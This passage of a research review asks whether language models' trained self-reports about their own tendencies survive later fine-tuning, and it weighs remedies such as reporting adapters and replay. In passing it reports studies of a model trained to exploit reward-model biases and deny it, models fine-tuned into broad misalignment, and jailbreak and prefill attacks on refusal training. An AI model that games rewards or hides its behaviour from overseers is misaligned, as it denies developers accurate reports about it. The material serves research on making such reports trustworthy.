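The reports were moderately accurate before this training, probably because the model's choices and reports both followed common sense. Training replaced the common-sense preferences with random ones, and the large model's accuracy fell before rising again. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned the new choices well, but the accuracy of their reports never recovered, and the reports ended up negatively correlated with what the models did. Anyone who had stopped training the large model at step 1,000, or tested only the small ones,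 would have concluded that training destroys self-report while the new skill keeps improving.

The researchers traced the recovery to a change in where the model stored its preferences. They removed the adapter's contribution layer by layer and found that the later checkpoint stored its preferences five or six layers earlier than the first one did. They hypothesize that the model already has a way to put preferences into words, but that it works only for preferences available early enough in the network.

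They then tested whether the location of the trained layers alone could affect the accuracy of the reports. A 14-billion-parameter model with adapters in all 40 layers gave inaccurate reports. When the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers on the same choices, the reports were much more accurate. Training only later layers didn't help. If this holds for other kinds of behaviour, six months of customer conversations could make the engineer's model bolder by changing its late layers. Its reports wouldn't reflect that change, even though the component that produces them was undamaged.

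When the same checkpoints could reason in writing before answering, their reports stayed fairly accurate throughout instead of collapsing early. This was a single run, but it suggests that the unfaithful checkpoint could still work out its preferences by reasoning. The collapse also did not occur in Gemma 4, where accurate reports either developed along with the choices or never appeared.

Another experiment from this study comes close to the case that Shenoy's results leave open, in which a model that can already report on itself learns a change. The researchers froze the two checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter model and trained a very small adapter on each, for 24 steps, to make choices for one new character. The reports about the new character had a correlation above 0.9 with its choices when the adapter was trained on the later checkpoint, and below 0.3 when it was trained on the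 earlier one.

The ability to report therefore carried over to a preference learned afterwards. But the researchers kept only pairs of adapters that met these two limits, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it does. The later training was also very short and consisted of more choices of the same kind.

In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) also report that ordinary fine-tuning can produce self-report. They trained Qwen3-8B to put randomly assigned words first or second in its answers to 500 general questions. The model then predicted those words better than before the training. But they allowed only the 50 assigned words as predictions, and the training had tied each question to one of them. A model could therefore succeed by producing the associated word whenever it saw the question, even if asked what another assistant would say.

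A model's self-reports can also return to normal faster than its behaviour. Researchers made three sizes of GPT-4.1 broadly harmful by fine-tuning them on false trivia answers or insecure code, then tried to reverse this by fine-tuning them on correct answers or secure code. The models' average rating of their own misalignment rose from 0.04 to 0.53 after the harmful training and fell to 0.19 after the corrective training. The full-sized models' behaviour returned almost to normal, but the two smaller sizes often remained more harmful than they were originally, even after their self-ratings had dropped. A developer who relied on those ratings might have stopped the corrective training too early.

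Some of this gap may exist because the researchers measured harm by keeping only the worst of ten answers to each prompt. A model that gives a harmful answer one time in ten could fairly describe itself as "mostly harmless", but its worst answer out of ten would be harmful for about 65% of prompts. These models also had not been trained to report on themselves. They may have called themselves harmful because the harmful characters they had learned to play would say so.

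### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained a model in self-report, fine-tuned it on unrelated data, and compared the decline of self-report with that of other abilities. The experiment would not need new methods. It could start with an open model and teach it three things:

- to state the weights behind its choices, or how often it does something
- to refuse requests on a harmless subject, such as beekeeping
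- to convert dates into an invented calendar.

Each ability would get the same number of examples, about the same amount of answer text and an adapter of the same rank, merged into the weights afterwards. The model's existing refusals would be a poor control because they came from far more training, though they would be worth measuring too. The calendar shows how quickly a small new skill disappears when it is unrelated to safety or self-report. All three tests should require written answers, so that a difference in format isn't mistaken for a difference in forgetting.

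The same model should learn all three abilities, so that they undergo the same updates. Comparing it with copies that learned only one ability each would show how much the abilities interfere with one another before any further training.

The next stage is fine-tuning on customer conversations, in three versions. The first would use conversations that never discuss the assistant itself. The second would add scripted denials, such as "I'm just a program and have no tendencies", to distinguish the effect of leaving self-report untrained from the effect of training against it. In the third, the experimenters would fine-tune a copy of the original model on the first set of conversations without the three adapters, and attach the adapters afterwards. If self-report survived in the third version but not in the first, the loss would come from fine-tuning with the adapters attached.

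The experimenters should test the model after 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 steps. Binder's models could predict their own behavior after 1,000 examples but no longer could after some larger number, and the Qwen3 model's reports went from poor at step 1,000 to good at step 3,000. A single measurement would have been misleading in either case.

The experimenters would also have to measure the model's behaviour again each time, because the correct self-report may have changed. This takes a lot of data. Suppose a model gambles in 30% of its choices and they want to detect a change of five percentage points. For the change to be twice its standard error, they need about 670 choices before the training and another 670 after it.

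With a hundred or so tendencies measured in this way, they could fit

report = a + b₀ × old behaviour + b₁ × new behaviour

across all of them. If b₁ is near 1 and b₀ near 0, the reports have kept up. If the values are the other way round, the reports are outdated, and if both are near 0, they reflect neither. The two can be told apart only if some tendencies have really changed. The experimenters should pick those using one set of choices and score the reports against another, or they will select tendencies that only seemed to change by chance. Adding the average behaviour of other models to the equation would reveal whether the model was describing AI assistants in general.

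The accuracy of the self-reports alone can't explain a failure, so the experimenters would also need to measure the share of questions to which the model gives a usable report, the accuracy of a probe for the model's present behaviour, and how quickly the model relearns to report on itself. To measure relearning, they would retrain the model on half of the tendencies, test it on the other half, and compare it with a copy that had the same customer training but had never learned to report on itself.

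| Answer rate | Accuracy about the changed model | Probe accuracy | Relearning | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | Not needed | Self-report survived |
| Low | High when it answers | High | Fast | The model became less ready to answer |
| High | Low, and reports fit the old behaviour | High | Fast or slow | The reports are outdated, though the new information is present |
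| High | Low, and reports fit neither behaviour | High | Fast | The information no longer reaches the answer |
| High | Low, and reports fit neither behaviour | Low | No faster than the comparison copy | The model lost the information, or the probe missed it |

The order in which the three abilities decline tests step 4. Decline is measured by R, the share of each trained gain that remains. For self-report, the gain should be in accuracy about the model as it is now. If self-report declines well before the other two, step 4 is right for this model and this data. If all three decline together, small recent additions are fragile in general, not just self-report.

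If refusal and self-report disappear while the calendar remains, that would be the best evidence so far for the analogy with safety training. But both might disappear because they are ways of talking to a user, which customer conversations also train. A second run on computer code instead of conversations would test this. If only refusal disappears, the most likely reason is that customer conversations reward willing answers, and the fragility of safety training would be weak evidence about self-report.

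## Ways to make trained self-report last

A company that wants its model's self-reports to last through six months of customer conversations could start with methods that have worked for refusals. Qi and colleagues tried changing the safety training itself and, separately, the fine-tuning that follows it. Both methods teach a model to keep giving the same answer, but a self-report sometimes has to change to stay correct.

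### Answers that begin badly and recover

Safety training normally gives a model no practice at stopping once it has begun a harmful answer. Qi's team used 256 examples to give it that practice. A typical answer begins describing the first step of building a bomb, then switches mid-sentence to a refusal. The harmful opening is 1 to 100 tokens long, and half of the time the team left it out, leaving an ordinary refusal. The loss counts only the refusal, so the model doesn't learn to write the harmful opening. The team also mixed in ordinary instructions, paired with the model's own earlier answers, to preserve the rest of its behaviour.

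After this training, the Llama-2 chat model produced harmful content 2.8% of the time when given five tokens of a harmful answer, down from 42.1%, and 4.5% when given forty, down from 57.0%. An attack that searches for characters to add to the request succeeded 18.4% of the time, down from 36.5%. On ordinary instructions, the model's win rate against an older model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Later fine-tuning on harmless data weakened its refusals less than before, which is the result that matters most to the company.

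The counterpart for self-report would be an example that opens with a denial, such as "I'm just a program and have no", and then turns into an accurate report. This apparently untested approach could help a model that still has the information but has learned from customer-support scripts to deny it.

The same refusal can follow any harmful opening, but a self-report that follows a denial has to state a fact, and the training example gives that fact as it was when someone measured it. If a model learns to recover from a denial by saying that it gambles in 30 of 100 choices, it may still say 30 after its behaviour has moved to 60. If training also uses openings with false figures and the model only ever sees figures corrected, it might learn to contradict whatever figure it has just written, so some openings would need to have correct figures.

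### Limiting change in the first tokens

Qi's team also designed a new loss for the later fine-tuning:

−Σ (2/βₜ) log σ(βₜ log(pₜ/qₜ)).

The sum runs over the tokens of an answer in the new data. pₜ is the probability that the model being trained gives to the correct token at position t, and qₜ is the probability given by a frozen copy from before the fine-tuning. σ is the same squeezing function as in DPO. The constant βₜ sets how strongly the model is kept close to the frozen copy at position t, and the factor 2/βₜ makes the gradient start at the same size as in ordinary fine-tuning.

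The gradient shows the effect more clearly. Each token pushes on the weights as it would in ordinary fine-tuning, multiplied by

2 / (1 + r^β),

where r is pₜ/qₜ, the factor by which fine-tuning has raised the token's probability, and β is the constant for that position. At the start r is 1, and so is the multiplier. The team set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once fine-tuning has made a token ten times as likely, the multiplier is about 0.02 at positions two to five and 0.89 from position six onwards. The model can learn most of the new task, but not a very different way of opening its answers.

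| Data used to fine-tune Llama-2 chat | Harmful answers, ordinary loss | Harmful answers, new loss | New-task score, ordinary loss | New-task score, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | – | – |
| "Absolutely obedient agent" identity | 79.5% | 8.1% | – | – |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

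The constraint only slightly reduced performance except in mathematics, where the model started at 25.5 and lost about a quarter of its improvement. Gemma lost none of its improvement there.

The company could use this loss unchanged on its customer conversations, where it would keep the openings of replies close to what they were. The results for summaries and database queries suggest that this can protect a behaviour absent from the new data. It might, for example, stop the model from answering every question about itself with "Thanks for getting in touch!" But it would not specifically protect whatever supplies the right figure later in the answer.

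To protect that figure, the company would have to add questions about the model to the data and keep its answers close to the frozen copy's. Suppose the frozen copy answers "30" and gives "60" a probability of 0.02, but the correct answer is now 60. With β at 2, an example containing the correct answer would train the model at full strength at first, but at only 2% of that strength once the probability of "60" reached 0.2. The loss would be working as designed but preserving an outdated report. Ordinary fine-tuning sometimes updates such answers on its own, as when Naphade and colleagues' model became better at predicting words it had just learned to write. Constraining the answers would also resist these updates.

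A looser version would keep the wording around the fact fixed but let the fact itself change. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* already computes a loss only on the tokens that make up numbers, so a loss that skips those tokens should be easy to build. This untested approach could preserve the model's tendency to give a figure, but it would not make the figure correct. Shi and colleagues' method of resetting neurons to their earlier values has a similar limit, because it might restore old facts along with the tendency to state them.

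### A separate reporting adapter

The company could avoid erosion altogether by putting the self-report training in an adapter and attaching it only to ask the model about itself. It would detach the adapter whenever the model serves customers or is trained on their conversations, so this training couldn't alter the adapter's weights.

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) built such an adapter for Llama-3.3-70B in *Split Personality Training*. After the model answers a user, they attach the adapter and add an instruction to review the answer. The model then writes a review that ends in "pass" or "fail". To create the training reviews, they gave a model each task under two system prompts, one neutral and one that invited misbehaviour such as flattery. A stronger model, which knew which prompt had produced each answer, wrote the reviews.

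They tested the adapter on a version of Llama that other researchers had trained to exploit the supposed biases of a reward model and to deny doing so. The biases were fictional, so an outside reader could not recognise them. The model never admitted an exploit without the adapter, but with it flagged 96.6% of the answers that contained one and passed 95.3% of those that did not. The unaltered Llama, reading the same answers, flagged 46.1% of the exploits. Much of the difference probably comes from information the model has about itself, although the adapter's training may also have made it a better reviewer in general. In many cases the model also listed its exploits when the team attached the adapter and asked it to talk about itself in an empty conversation, which is closer to what the engineer wants.

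But Dietz's team trained the adapter on the altered Llama, so it didn't have to work after a later change to the model. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter is better evidence on that point because it described hidden habits in models that other people had altered. It also matches this remedy closely, because a detached adapter can't influence what the model learns from customers.

No published study appears to have tested an introspection adapter through successive updates to its model. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoRA*, ran such a test with an adapter for an ordinary task. They fine-tuned it on Llama-3.1-8B, then continued to pretrain the model on biomedical papers, product reviews, computer science papers and news, in that order. On a test of general knowledge, the old adapter did worse with every updated model than with the original, but better than no adapter. Among the four updated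 models, it did best with the last, which had received the most extra training, so the kind of update seems to matter more than the amount.

In another test, Xu's team weighted the adapter by 1.9 and the model's update by 0.6, instead of adding both at full strength. Accuracy at sorting newsgroup posts rose from 35.6% to 77.2%. The company can turn the adapter up, but if it turned the update down, it would be questioning a different model from the one its customers use.

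An adapter takes up very little storage. *Heirloom* (2026), a study of personal adapters on phones, reports that a rank-16 adapter for a model with 1.7 billion parameters is 35 megabytes. It also notes that a newer base model may have fewer layers, different kinds of layer and a different vocabulary, in which case the old adapter doesn't fit it. Yoshida and colleagues' delta-aware adapter, which was more accurate than the standard kind on unfamiliar models, reads the output of the later training separately, so the company would have to keep the customer training in an adapter too.

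### Replaying self-report examples

If the self-report training is already in the model's main weights, the company can mix self-report examples into the later training. This method, called replay, works well against forgetting in general, but its usual forms would preserve the model's old reports even when they are no longer accurate. Marek and colleagues define forgetting as a change in a model's outputs on earlier data, and their most effective method penalises the KL divergence between the old and new predictions on such data. By that definition, a report that correctly moves from 30 to 60 counts as forgetting, and the penalty would discourage the change.

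In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) use a frozen copy of the model, saved before the update, to write the replay answers. That is reasonable for mathematics, where the right answers don't change. But if the frozen copy were asked about its tendencies, it would at best describe its own, not those of the model being trained.

Replay for self-report therefore needs labels measured again on the current model. The only direct evidence for such replay comes from early tests by Binder and colleagues, in which mixing in self-prediction examples seemed to help. Work on another skill suggests that a little replay may be enough. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on correct solutions to mathematics problems, using either 579 solutions about eight times each or 4,480 solutions once each. Both versions then solved about 95% of new problems.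 After one pass of unrelated instruction training, the score of the version trained on repeated solutions fell to 86.0%, while the other version's score stayed level.

Replaying 6.25% of the original solutions prevented the damage in a shorter later stage of training. So did using a different solution each time a problem was repeated in the original training. If self-report behaves the same way, a company with only fifty correct reports should reword them each time it trains on them. However, Sheikh's solutions reinforced a skill the model already had, and the correct answers to the problems could not change.

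The cost of a fresh label depends on what the model has to report.

| What the model reports | Studied by | Source of a fresh label | Work needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The place of an injected vector | Hahami and colleagues | The experimenters' choice | None beyond the injection |
| A property of its next answer | Binder and colleagues | The model's current answer | One answer per label |
| Whether its answer contained misbehaviour | Dietz and colleagues | Known system prompts and a stronger model's review | Two answers and a review per task |
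| Whether it has become safer or riskier | Yoshida and colleagues | Scored answers to harmful requests | 1,523 answers for 13 categories |
| How often it gambles | No published test after an update | New measurements of its choices | About 670 choices to detect a five-point change |

The labels that are easy to produce are of limited use to the engineer, who wants to know about the model's tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model to predict its next answer barely improved its reports about how it generally behaves. The labels in the last two rows would help more, but producing them requires the behavioural tests that self-report was meant to avoid. Yoshida and colleagues present self-report as an easy first check before a full evaluation, and self-report can't serve that purpose if the full evaluation has to come first.

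As a compromise, the company could measure only some of the tendencies. At 670 choices each, measuring ten would take 6,700 choices, compared with 67,000 for all 100. The company could train the model on five of the ten and check its reports on the other five before trusting it about the remaining ninety. Plunkett and colleagues found that training on correct reports about some characters improved reports about others, which gives some reason to hope that this would work, but nobody has tried it on a model that has changed since its self-report training.

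Replay also leaves less room for other training. When Cho's team gave 59 of 256 training examples to replay, the largest loss on any of four older tasks shrank from 1.56 to 0.68 points, but the gain on medical questions fell from 1.17 to 0.49. These are averages of only two runs. Replay also protected tasks that it didn't include. After training on a different task, average accuracy on the four older tasks fell by 4.34 points without replay and rose by 1.07 with replay of other material. Replaying a broad mixture without self-reports might therefore preserve some of the ability to report without reinforcing any particular report, though no one has tested this either.

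### Repeating the training after each update

The company could also finish the customer training and then train self-report again. It would need one set of fresh labels per update, whereas labels for replay can go out of date while the training is still running. But the reports would be unreliable until the retraining was done.

Retraining may be quick. Sheikh's model, which had been trained on repeated solutions, fell to 59.3% after a harsher later stage. Five updates of reasoning training, on 160 examples in all, then closed 98% of the gap to the model that had seen each solution once. But the repetition had made the first model fragile, so a company that reran the same self-report examples every month might make the next loss of self-report worse.

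Some training text may be reusable after a model changes. Dietz's team trained one adapter on answers from the unaltered Llama and another on answers from the altered one, and both reached 96.0% accuracy overall. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the first adapter's training data included topics close to the test and the second's left them out. A review of a given answer stays correct after the model changes, but a statement about how often the model gambles may not.

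Rebuilding an introspection adapter takes a lot of work. Shenoy's team list 682 altered copies across their eight training categories, and the method is worthwhile because one adapter then serves many models. A new adapter might also reveal less about recent changes. Their adapters reported habits less often when the habit had been in the model throughout the adapter's training, so an adapter rebuilt after six months of customer conversations might fit the model better but reveal less about what those months had changed. Keeping the old adapter and questioning the model with each in turn would be an easy precaution.

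Retraining on a single version of the model also lets it memorise the new answers. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* cites work by Tang and colleagues in which accurate reports relied on information that accompanied the signal, and training on deliberate interventions reduced that reliance. The company could get some of the same benefit by saving a copy of the model every month and training one adapter across all the copies, with labels measured on each. Memorising one answer would then not be enough, as in Shenoy's method. But six copies are far fewer than Shenoy's team used, and the company would have to run the behavioural tests six times.

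Another option is to change the customer training so that self-reports stay accurate as the model changes. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, a 14-billion-parameter model reported new preferences much more accurately when the researchers trained only its early layers. Confining customer training to those layers would require no self-report labels. However, the researchers tested this only with planted preferences, so it might not work for unintended side effects of training. The model might also learn less about serving customers.
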